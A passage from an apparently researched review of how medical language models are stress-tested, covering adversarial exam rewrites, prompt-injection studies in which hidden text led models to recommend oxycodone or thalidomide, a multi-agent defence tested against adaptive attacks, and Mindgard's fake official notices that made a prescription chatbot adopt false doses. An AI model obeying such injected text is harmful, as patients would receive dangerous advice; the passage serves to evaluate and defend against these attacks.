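This difference did not show up in diagnostic accuracy. On real admission notes from ten Chinese hospitals, DeepSeek-R1 and the Copilot model tied for first place, each with a fully correct diagnosis in 30 of 47 cases (64%). On questions about discharge summaries, they scored 90.8% and 92.5%. The 64% is well below the 89% to 95% that earlier studies reported for GPT-4 on exam-style cases. Yang, Tian and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the messiness of real records and partly to the task, which required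 models to write out a complete diagnosis instead of picking one from a list.

Their misinformation test used 50 requests, but these covered only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty. Some of the claims, such as coffee being bad for the heart, have no settled answer, so producing text that supported them was at most a minor failure. The user in this test also wanted false text, whereas Pan and colleagues' attacker tries to get a wrong answer to a question that has a right one.

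### Whether each question still has one right answer

A failure counts against a model only if the rewritten question has a single defensible answer. Two physicians judged 100 samples of each of three kinds of rewriting. They accepted as valid 97% of the questions with impossible values, 96% of the inverted questions and 86% of those with extra options. Pan and colleagues regard answer negation and narrative distraction as effectively always valid.

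Even a small share of faulty rewritings can affect many questions, because the software rewrites each question repeatedly. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers sensibly will often disagree with it, and the software then records a failure and stops. If one rewriting in 20 is faulty, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty version over five attempts. That is far too few to explain a failure rate of 94%, or even o4-mini's 69%, but it could inflate both.

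Choice expansion is the most likely source of such faults. In the ankle example, a brace is a reasonable treatment for a sprain, but a model that chose both rest and a brace would fail. One of the study's real examples asks why a contraceptive failed in a woman taking rifampin, a tuberculosis drug. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the expected answer, that rifampin boosts a particular liver enzyme, and an added option, that rifampin speeds up the hormone's removal by another chemical route. Rifampin does boost that route too, so a model told that several options could be correct had some reason to pick both.

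Answer negation has a different problem, because exam questions usually ask for the best option, and removing it does not make every other option wrong. A cautious doctor might still prefer an X-ray of the ankle to "None of the options are correct".

Pan and colleagues put most weight on question inversion, which did the most damage of the six. They argue that a model that cannot handle the word "not" is relying on "surface-level pattern matching" rather than on an understanding of the medicine. The scoring suggests another explanation. In the original question, the model has to find the best of five options. In the inverted one, it has to list the other four, and a list with one missing counts as wrong. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all five judgements right only 59% of the time:

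$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

So a fairly competent model could fail on 41% of inverted questions without having memorised anything. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say which of five conditions were not the most likely cause of a patient's swollen right ureter. It named three of the four correct answers and left out an enlarged prostate. An enlarged prostate can also block the flow of urine, so this answer would have been sensible if the question had asked which causes were unlikely.

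The instruction that several options may be correct also makes the results harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues report that they selected questions the models had answered correctly in the original form, then used the new instruction in every later test. If so, some of the failures of Gemma-3, MedGemma and Llama-4-Scout were caused by the instruction rather than the attacker, because the instruction alone had already lowered these models' scores by more than a third.

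The physicians checked whether the questions were valid but did not sit the exam themselves, so there are no human scores to compare with the models'. A doctor with five chances to get a trick question wrong would presumably do so sometimes. The results are good evidence that MedQA scores do not carry over to reworded questions, but much weaker evidence that the models owe those scores to memorisation.

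### How close the rewritings come to real use

Pan and colleagues rate three of their six rewritings as unlikely in practice, but defend them as tests of whether a model has understood the medicine. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies from 2024 and 2025, including the first version of Pan and colleagues' study. Two physicians judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly have put each study's questions to a model in routine work. Only 11 studies met this standard throughout. Pan and colleagues' first version did not, and the reviewers also noted that it involved no medical experts. The revised version describes checks by physicians on most of its tests.

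The reviewers rejected the study for "intentional misrepresentation", meaning deceptive intent that would not arise in a real clinical exchange. That objection is fair if the aim is to predict how a model will do in ordinary use, but weak against a security test, since an attacker sets out to deceive the model. For security, it matters more whether anyone could make the change and would gain by it. Nobody gains much by asking a chatbot which treatments are not the best ones, but a patient who wants a particular drug can easily write that his last doctor recommended it. An attacker who can use prompt injection doesn't need to reword the question at all.

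The results for cognitive bait therefore matter most, but Pan and colleagues contradict themselves about them. In their results section, they call cognitive bait highly effective on both exam questions and open-ended cases, but in their discussion they describe cognitive-bias attacks on MedQA as ineffective. They suggest that models have learned to ignore such cues in familiar exam language.

They also rate impossible values as highly realistic, because people do mistype figures in medical records. But the test adds a note and an extra option about false information, which real records don't have. It also treats every oversight alike, even though overlooking a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose could kill someone. A model that ignores a pulse of 720 and still recommends rest for the ankle fails the question, though the patient would get the right care.

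### Open-ended cases and three other tests

Pan and colleagues ran four more tests, with different rules. Only the MedQA attack used the five-round loop.

| Test | Starting cases | Attack | Average failure | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 100 per model | Up to five adaptive rounds | 94% | Answer key |
| HealthBench | 192 | One targeted rewriting | 76% | GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians on 95.9% of items |
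| Privacy | 81 | None, then four disguises | 86%, then 91% | GPT-4o, which agreed with physicians on 93.0% |
| Bias | 415 | Four rewritings chosen to suit the model's first answer | 87% | Any change in the majority of five answers |
| Hallucination | 131 | None | 74% | A detector that was right on 81.9% of test items |

HealthBench is a collection of open-ended health cases with physician-written grading criteria. The attacking program picked a criterion that the model's first answer had met, such as sending the user to an emergency department, and rewrote the prompt once to try to make the model's new answer miss it. Pan and colleagues attacked only the six models that had scored best on these cases. All six failed more than 70% of the time, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

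This attack had only one attempt, so repetition did not inflate the 76%. Physicians also accepted between 92% and 97% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the kind of rewriting. In those two respects, the result is stronger than the 94% on MedQA. But a failure here means missing one chosen criterion, and even the best model had scored only 42% on this benchmark before any attack. A model might drop a criterion after any change to the prompt, including a harmless one. Because the study did not include harmless rewordings for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 76% is due to the trick.

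The privacy test measured whether models would write text that breaks American or European privacy rules when a user asked for it, for example by revealing a patient's details on social media, not whether they could guard a secret. The 86% failure rate in the study's summary is for these plain requests, before any attack. Reminding the models to follow the privacy rules lowered it to 67%. Pan and colleagues then tried their disguises on the models that had done better with the reminder. The most effective disguise added a line about keeping the patient's information confidential to a request to disclose it. With all the disguises together, even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, failed in 73% of cases.

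In the bias test, the attacking program changed the patient's identity, language or emotional tone, or added a sentence that appealed to a common bias, such as deference to a senior doctor. The added sentences changed 81% of answers, while each of the other three methods changed about 24%. In their discussion, Pan and colleagues group these results together and write that "cognitive or demographic cues" altered recommendations in 81% of tests, which greatly overstates the effect of demographics. A changed answer is not always worse, because the questions deliberately leave out details, and a doctor with little else to go on might reasonably give some weight to a senior colleague's view.

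For the hallucination test, Pan and colleagues used a fixed set of 131 prompts instead of an adaptive attack. Earlier testers had collected these prompts because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave false answers to them. The 74% failure rate therefore applies to prompts known to be hard, and it would be lower on ordinary questions. It also doesn't match the reported averages for proprietary models (62.6%) and open-source ones (72.5%), which imply about 67% overall. The difference is probably due to a correction for the detector's mistakes, which would raise 67% to roughly 74%.

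When Pan and colleagues replaced the automated OpenAI judges with Claude models, the new verdicts closely matched the old ones on privacy (a kappa of 0.905) and on HealthBench (0.844). The choice of judge made a big difference for hallucinations. The OpenAI-based detector agreed with physicians moderately well, with a kappa of 0.638, but the Claude-based one had a kappa of only 0.369. The MedQA result needed no judge, so its weak point is the answer key.

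### Fixed scenarios and an attacker that reacts

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the same 690 scenarios. The researchers work at John Snow Labs, a health-care AI company. Three clinicians prepared the scenarios in advance, on subjects ranging from drug errors to privacy and medical billing. Some contained traps such as missing context, conflicting details or altered demographics. The test was adversarial but not adaptive, because no program used a model's answer to make another attempt.

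Average scores were high, ranging from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o, which scored 0.948, was also in Pan and colleagues' test, where every model failed on at least 69% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

These results are compatible. Feier and colleagues average partial credit over all scenarios, so a model that gets most things right in every answer scores well. Pan and colleagues start from questions the model can answer and count a failure if any of up to five replies is wrong. The two studies also used different questions. The difference between 0.948 and a failure rate of at least 69% is therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker gains by reacting to the answers.

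Pan and colleagues' data partly isolate the gain from adapting. The best rewriting, applied alone, succeeded 60% of the time on average, while the full loop reached 94%. But the loop could make more attempts as well as adapt. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test a program that has the same six rewritings and five attempts but chooses rewritings in random order, without seeing the answers.

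Feier and colleagues argue that a model's worst answers are a better measure of safety than its average score. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. The older model isn't necessarily safer, because a minimum can rest on one answer out of 690, and different scenarios might reverse the order. Nobody searched for worse answers either, so the minimum is only the worst one that happened to turn up.

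The scoring adds to the doubt. GPT-5 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, finishing second. Human reviewers checked about 10% of the answers, including all those the researchers considered high-risk. They found that GPT-5 had been too generous to replies whose sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step, including in cases of chest pain and suicidal thoughts. It had also missed some scenarios in which a model changed its recommendation after the patient's demographics changed.

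A fixed set of scenarios also loses value once developers can train on it. Pan and colleagues' software writes new versions of the questions at each run, and an attack on 100 questions costs only $8 to $12, so a developer could repeat it after every update. Repeating it would be useful because the newest model in their study dates from June 2025, and later models may fail at different rates. Pan and colleagues concede that developers could still fit their models to the particular attacks in the test, and a model trained to handle these six kinds of rewriting might fail on a seventh.

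## Hidden instructions in patient consultations and a defence against them

Prompt injection adds an attacker's text to a model's input. The attacker can type the text as a user, which is direct injection, or leave it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a medical record, which is indirect injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, which covers health systems, treats jailbreaking as a related but distinct attack in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards. The user might present a request as fiction, as in the DeepSeek misinformation test.

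### Why the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

Suppose a clinic asks a language model to summarise a referral letter, and the letter contains a sentence telling the model which drug to recommend. The clinic's request is an instruction and the letter is data, but the model receives both in the same stream of text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so the database never runs the contents. Language models don't enforce this separation, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*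 (2024) compares language models with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands into the phone. Phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Developers try to separate the sources by labelling each piece of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, retrieved material or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to give each a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the labels work. They put identical passages of web text inside different labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the labels.

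They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% on the probe for reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when every label was removed, and 85% when all of the text was labelled as the user's message. The text's style affected the score more than its label did. This conversation involved one small open model, but tests on others gave similar results. When text written like a user's message was labelled as retrieved material, the probes rated it only 9% to 20% likely to be retrieved material.

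This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data through ordinary prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

A test set of ordinary consultations cannot reveal this weakness because the style of the text always matches its label. Both patient messages and records sound like what they are labelled as. A model that judges by style will therefore treat them exactly as a model that obeys the labels would, and both will have the same clean accuracy. Testers can distinguish the two models only with cases in which style and label conflict, and they have to write these cases themselves because routine clinical work doesn't produce them.

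*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a medical benchmark of prompt injection with 9,697 cases, with injections in the user's message or in retrieved documents. It measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the answer would seriously harm a patient. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, an earlier study of models that read images, notes that an attacker can hide injected text from people in a picture, in a file's metadata or in characters that do not show on the screen.

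### Twelve scenarios and 216 conversations

Lee, Jun and colleagues tested hidden prompt injections in simulated consultations with three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers, mainly from Asan Medical Center and Inha University in South Korea, published the study in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 as *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*.

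Five clinicians sorted 12 scenarios into three levels of harm. The three moderate scenarios involved recommending red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes, where it might delay proper treatment. The four high-harm scenarios involved recommending ginseng for cancer or rectal bleeding, and the opioid oxycodone for a cough. The five at the highest level included recommending oxycodone for a headache, a dangerous combination of a painkiller and an antidepressant, and thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, although the drug causes severe birth defects.

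Each conversation had six turns. Lee and colleagues inserted the attacker's text at the third turn, along with the patient's request for treatment. In some scenarios the text used details of the patient's case to make the product seem suitable, and in others it cited invented studies or guidelines. They checked the model's main recommendation at the fourth turn and its advice again at the sixth, after a question about safety. They ran every scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

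| Unsafe recommendation | Made at the fourth turn | Still there at the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Ginseng | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Opioids | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Dangerous drug combination | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Drugs harmful in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| All | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

In the control conversations, the models made the unsafe recommendation 4 times in 108 (3.7%). A developer who tested them only on the controls would have found that they avoided the dangerous product more than 96% of the time. With the injection, they avoided it in fewer than 6% of conversations.

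The control arm matters most for opioids because 10 of the 36 opioid controls also contained mildly inappropriate advice at the sixth turn. The attack may therefore account for only about 8 of the 18 opioid recommendations that persisted.

The bad advice also persisted more often in some models than in others. It remained at the sixth turn in 31 of 36 conversations with Gemini and 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini, but in only 14 of 36 (38.9%) with Claude 3 Haiku. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports over 80% for all three, which the paper's figure for Claude 3 Haiku contradicts. Chatbots normally process the whole conversation again before each reply, which probably explains why one injection can keep working after the attacker has gone.

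The paper also appears to have swapped two results. It gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the most harmful scenarios and 93.3% (42 of 45) for the high-harm ones. But the five scenarios at the highest level would make 45 conversations, and the four high-harm ones would make 36. Correcting this makes little difference to the conclusion. A more important limit is that the 108 attacked conversations are three repeats of 36 combinations of model and scenario, so they provide less evidence than 108 separate cases would.

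### Five trials on each larger model

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This time they added the hidden text to the patient's first message and followed the conversation for four turns. They ran the scenario five times per model with the hidden text and five times without it.

The attack succeeded in all five trials with GPT-5, all five with Gemini and four of five with Claude. In the remaining trial, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself. None of the controls produced the unsafe recommendation.

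These results show that the attack could work on the leading models of the time, but there were too few trials to estimate how often it would. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 100%. The trials also covered only one scenario. Lee and colleagues refined the attack after Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three of its trials, so we can't conclude that the newer Claude model was easier to fool. All three companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

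### Who could alter a patient's messages

The 94.4% success rate is for attacks whose text had already reached the model. It doesn't measure how likely a patient is to encounter such an attack. Lee and colleagues call the route "conceptual" but realistic, and suggest that a compromised browser extension or plug-in could change a message before it leaves the patient's computer.

This is technically possible but difficult. Malicious code with that much control over the browser could often change the model's reply on the patient's screen too, which would make injection unnecessary. One advantage of injection is that if the patient asks whether the drug is safe, the model can generate a justification that fits her case. Lee and colleagues also write that prompt injections require no privileged access, which is true of injection through text on a public web page but not through code inside a patient's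 browser.

Attacks seem more likely to come through material that the system retrieves. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider medical systems that look up similar cases in a database before answering. If the database accepts contributions from users or automated feeds, an attacker can add false records without access to the model. Attackers could also use hospital notes, because clinicians often copy text into them from earlier notes and other systems.

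The attacker may also be the patient. Someone who wants a particular drug can type the prompt injection himself, without any malware, and try again if the first attempt fails. This is a concern for any chatbot that handles prescriptions, such as the one approved for a pilot in Utah.

### Checking clinical judgments against the patient's findings

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested injections in medical records and proposed a defence. They studied multi-agent systems, in which several instances of a language model act as different specialists, discuss a case and reach a joint decision. In principle, one specialist could catch an injection that fooled another.

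Using several AI specialists instead of a single model mostly did not prevent these attacks. Researchers added a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer to the record in each of 591 MedQA exam questions. Two of the eight kinds of passage gave the model an instruction, and the other six used persuasion. Every specialist reads the same record, so the same passage can mislead most of them. The success rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model switched to the attacker's answer. With Qwen, the success rate was 28.7% against a single model and 26.8% against MDAgents, a system of several specialists. With Llama-3.3, the attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

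Existing defences often failed because they looked for instructions. The detector PromptGuard 2 stopped both kinds of instruction completely but had no effect on the six kinds of persuasion. The hardest passages to catch resembled ordinary notes, such as one that attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists. Even with the best existing defence, that note succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

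Yet when Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed an injection to check the same passage against the patient's findings, it rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. Their defence makes this check a separate stage. One of their examples is a newborn exposed to HIV, whom MDAgents would normally treat with the antiviral drug zidovudine. After the injection of a false specialist note, it recommends reassurance instead. The defence then takes four steps:

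1. A small language model, the labeler, sorts the sentences in the record into observations, such as symptoms and test results, and interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations. The false note is an interpretation.
2. A second model, the screener, looks for any interpretation that supports the system's decision or rules out an alternative. If it finds none, the decision stands. Here the false note supports reassurance, so the check continues.
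3. The checker judges each interpretation using only the observations and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's decision. It accepts a true statement that the newborn is at high risk, and rejects the false note.
4. The defence deletes the rejected sentences and the system decides again. MDAgents now recommends zidovudine.

The first step prevents the false note from being used as evidence for its own claims. When Sakib and colleagues removed this step, the attack using the specialist note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of about 10%.

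With all four steps, the average success rate of the eight attacks fell to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system. Accuracy on unaltered records changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The defence was less effective on MPIB, where the unsafe recommendation is in a retrieved document and the model writes a free-form answer. There, the share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%.

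The small change in clean accuracy may understate how much the defence would reduce accuracy on real patient records. Those records are full of other doctors' diagnoses and plans, whereas exam questions contain few clinical judgments for the defence to remove, and it intervened in only about 1% of the unaltered records. Sakib and colleagues tested its effect on good advice by adding true notes that supported the correct answer. These raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence. On the hardest set of questions, true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut that to 52%. The checker tends to delete what it can't confirm, so the loss is greatest on questions the model is least able to answer without a specialist's opinion.

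The defence also assumes that the observations are true. An attacker who changes a laboratory value would corrupt the evidence the checker relies on, and Sakib and colleagues leave that problem to the systems that supply the data.

### When the attacker can try again

The eight attacks were fixed passages, written without knowledge of the defence. Sakib and colleagues therefore also ran two adaptive attacks on 100 MedQA questions with Qwen. These two tests give the attacker different advantages.

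In the first test, the attacker knows how the defence works and writes each passage to target one of its steps. For example, one passage presents a recommendation as a finding so that the labeler will sort it wrongly. The attacker cannot revise the passages. In the second test, a language model is given the system's answer but no information about the defence, and it rewrites its passage up to five times. The attack counts as successful if any version works. The table gives the success rates against MDAgents, and its top row shows the average for the fixed attacks from the larger test.

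| Attack | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed passages, average | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| Aimed at the labeler | 19% | 3% |
| Aimed at the screener | 52% | 13% |
| Aimed at the checker | 38% | 7% |
| Rewritten, starting from an instruction | 77% | 31% |
| Rewritten, starting from an argument | 64% | 27% |

Results for the single model were similar. Across both systems, attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases with the defence in place, compared with 19% to 52% without it. Self-rewriting attacks succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence, compared with 54% to 84% without it.

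In the first test, attackers who knew the defence beat it in at most one case in seven. In the second, attackers who knew nothing about it but could keep trying succeeded in about one case in three. The defence also removed a smaller share of successful attacks in the second test (46% to 60%) than in the first (71% to 84%). If a paper had reported only the first test, its figures would have been true, but readers would probably have taken them as the worst case, because knowing the defence sounds like the greatest advantage an attacker could have.

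The rewriting attacker may not have learned much from the answers. He had up to six attempts, counting the original passage. In the larger test, the fixed argument succeeded against the defended MDAgents 4.4% of the time. Six independent attempts at that rate would give:

$$1-(1-0.044)^6 \approx 24\%$$

That is close to the observed 27%. For the fixed instruction, which succeeded 9.1% of the time, the same calculation gives 44%, more than the observed 31%. The two tests used different numbers of questions, and real attempts are not independent, but extra attempts alone could explain the rise.

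A hospital's risk therefore depends mainly on whether an attacker can see the system's answers. Someone who plants a false document on the web usually can't see what a hospital's system does with it, but patients using a chatbot can, as can staff and anyone who first rehearses the attack on the same product.

Sakib and colleagues write that their defence "remains effective" against both kinds of attack. That is fair if it means the defence still helps, but a system that gives the attacker's answer in a third of cases is not safe. The true worst case is probably higher than 35%, because they did not test an attacker who both knows the defence and can revise the attack. They also concede that an attacker who optimises the text with access to the defence's models may do better.

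Few defences are tested even this rigorously. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the evaluations of several published defences had left out adaptive attacks, the same omission that weakened the claims for the detector of altered medical images. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that none of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection withstood strong adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

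*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on a limited set of hand-written attacks may still fail on new ones, even in the same scenario.

A failed adaptive attack can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, tested it against an automated attacker designed to improve its text by learning from its successes. The attacker received no useful signal, so it could not improve. The paper does not treat this failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

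### Limiting what an injection can reach

David C recommends designing a system on the assumption that some injections will succeed. He suggests, for example, that a model should have no more access than an outsider while it reads that outsider's text. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a redesign of this kind on an application that writes medical reports, including reports on patients with suspected COVID-19.

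In the original design, one model had access to every tool and all the patient data. The application also assembled the model's input on the user's side, where a user with the right software could change it before it reached the server. The redesign divides the work among several models, each with only the data and tools it needs. It assembles the input on the server, blocks each model from using tools not on its list, and screens requests for known signs of prompt injection.

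Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and ran each attack once on each of five small commercial models. He did not run the third route's attacks against the redesign, because users could no longer change the input in transit. This gave 300 runs against the original design and 200 against the redesign.

| Route | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Text in retrieved X-ray records | 31 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
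| Text in the patient's clinical notes | 42 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Changes to the input in transit | 59 of 100 | Not run |

Adding up each column would give 44% for the original design and 17.5% for the redesign. These totals exaggerate the improvement on the attacks used against both designs, because only the original's total includes the most successful route. On the two shared routes, success fell from 36.5% to 17.5%. Closing the third route is also a real gain, but it follows from the design and Kearns did not measure it. A user who can write in the clinical notes can still attack through them.

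How much the redesign helped depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks that tried to extract data, misuse a tool or replace the report succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before the redesign and 3 of 120 after it, and none of those three revealed a patient's record. The redesign was much less effective against attacks on the diagnosis, which made up 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded. When the false text was in the clinical notes, attacks on the diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it.

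The difference makes sense. A model without access to other patients' records cannot reveal them, whatever instructions an attacker injects. But a model that writes diagnoses must be able to read the clinical notes and state a diagnosis, so an attacker who wants a different diagnosis needs no further access. Two of the attacks, written to look like a physician's notes, worked on all five models under both designs.

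Ordinary validation would have missed that false clinical notes could change the diagnosis about as easily after the redesign as before. The share of reports that were complete and accurate rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, and every model improved, so someone comparing the two designs on those figures would see only a better product.

The study has several weaknesses. Kearns wrote the attacks, built the defences and scored the results alone, knowing which design had produced each report. He grouped the attacks by goal only after seeing the results. He changed many things at once, and of the 43 attacks that worked only on the original design, he could credit the screening with stopping at most six and the tool lists with another six. Since he tested no adaptive attacks, the attack success rates he reports for the redesign are probably too low. *The Model Knows Better* found that attacks that could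 rewrite themselves did far better than fixed ones, and nothing in Kearns's redesign would prevent repeated attempts.

Kearns suggests not relying on the language model to report the most important values. The application already runs a separate image classifier that estimates the probability of COVID-19 from the X-ray. After the language model has finished, the application could insert that figure into the report and flag any sentence that contradicts it. Kearns has not tested this defence. It would help only where a separate tool produces the answer, which is not the case for most treatment choices, and the image classifier would still need protection against altered pixels.

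## A prescription chatbot approved for a pilot in Utah

Limits on what a model can see and do, like those Kearns tested, are also the main defence for a chatbot that renews real prescriptions. Doctronic, a New York company, has run the chatbot in Utah since December 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

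### What the state agreed to

In 2024, Utah created an office that can temporarily suspend rules so that companies can try out AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out Doctronic's terms. The agreement runs for 12 months, and the state may extend it once by up to another 12.

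Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI may authorise a renewal itself, and the state will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The state also will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. The AI is exempt from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The agreement does not take away patients' right to sue.

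The original list had 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances and injectables. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves his identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
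2. The software reads the photograph, matches the name, and looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
3. The chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

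Doctors check fewer of the AI's renewals as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires review only for the first 250 patients overall, which could leave the rarer drugs almost unchecked. For example, five of the 192 drugs on the list prevent blood clots. If each patient renewed one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would ask for one of these. Some press accounts describe a stricter first phase. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* report that doctors would review the first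 250 renewals in each category of drug. The list has nine categories, so that would mean 2,250 reviews.

Doctronic has to report how often doctors agree with its AI, but Utah's contract with the company sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. Utah did set minimums for Legion, another company that renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

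The agreement doesn't require anyone to attack Doctronic's system either. Its cybersecurity terms cover data leaks, separate testing environments and checks that nobody has altered the software, none of which would stop a patient from typing something misleading. When the pilot was announced, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) mentioned concerns that patients struggling with addiction might manipulate the system to get drugs.

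### The study behind the 99.2%

Nolan reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), whose eight authors all belonged to Doctronic's research group. They compared the system with board-certified clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth consultations. Treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and top diagnoses in 81%, and the researchers found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical claims). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

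The system's treatment plan differed from the clinician's in only four of the 500 cases, but its top diagnosis differed in about 95. So in at least about 90 cases, they disagreed about the most likely illness but still had matching plans. This may be because related illnesses often need the same treatment. A cold and a mild sinus infection, for example, may both call for rest and painkillers. The researchers may also have been generous about what counted as a match.

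Urgent care is also a different task from renewal. An urgent-care clinician diagnoses a new complaint, whereas a clinician renewing a prescription already has a diagnosis and a drug to work from and checks whether anything has changed, such as a pregnancy, failing kidneys or a second drug that interacts with the first. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in an Associated Press story that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Nobody outside the company had reviewed the study, according to the same story.

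The study used ordinary consultations, which nobody had altered to make the system fail, so it provides no evidence about attacks. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) also points out this limit. The 99.2% therefore resembles clean accuracy, but it measures agreement with one clinician, not whether the treatment was right.

### What Mindgard got the public chatbot to accept

Mindgard, a London company, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026 and published its findings in March. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains from publicity about flaws in AI products. Axios published the first press report, *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

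Mindgard's researchers used fake official notices to make the chatbot adopt false medical guidance. It then treated 30 milligrams every 12 hours as the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, which is three times the typical dose for most adults. It also treated COVID-19 vaccines as suspended by the authorities and methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment.

Most of these changes lasted only for the session. But SC Media reports that Mindgard found a way to make changes persist by using the SOAP note, a standard format for clinical records. A doctor who later relied on such a note could mistake a false dose for part of the patient's history.

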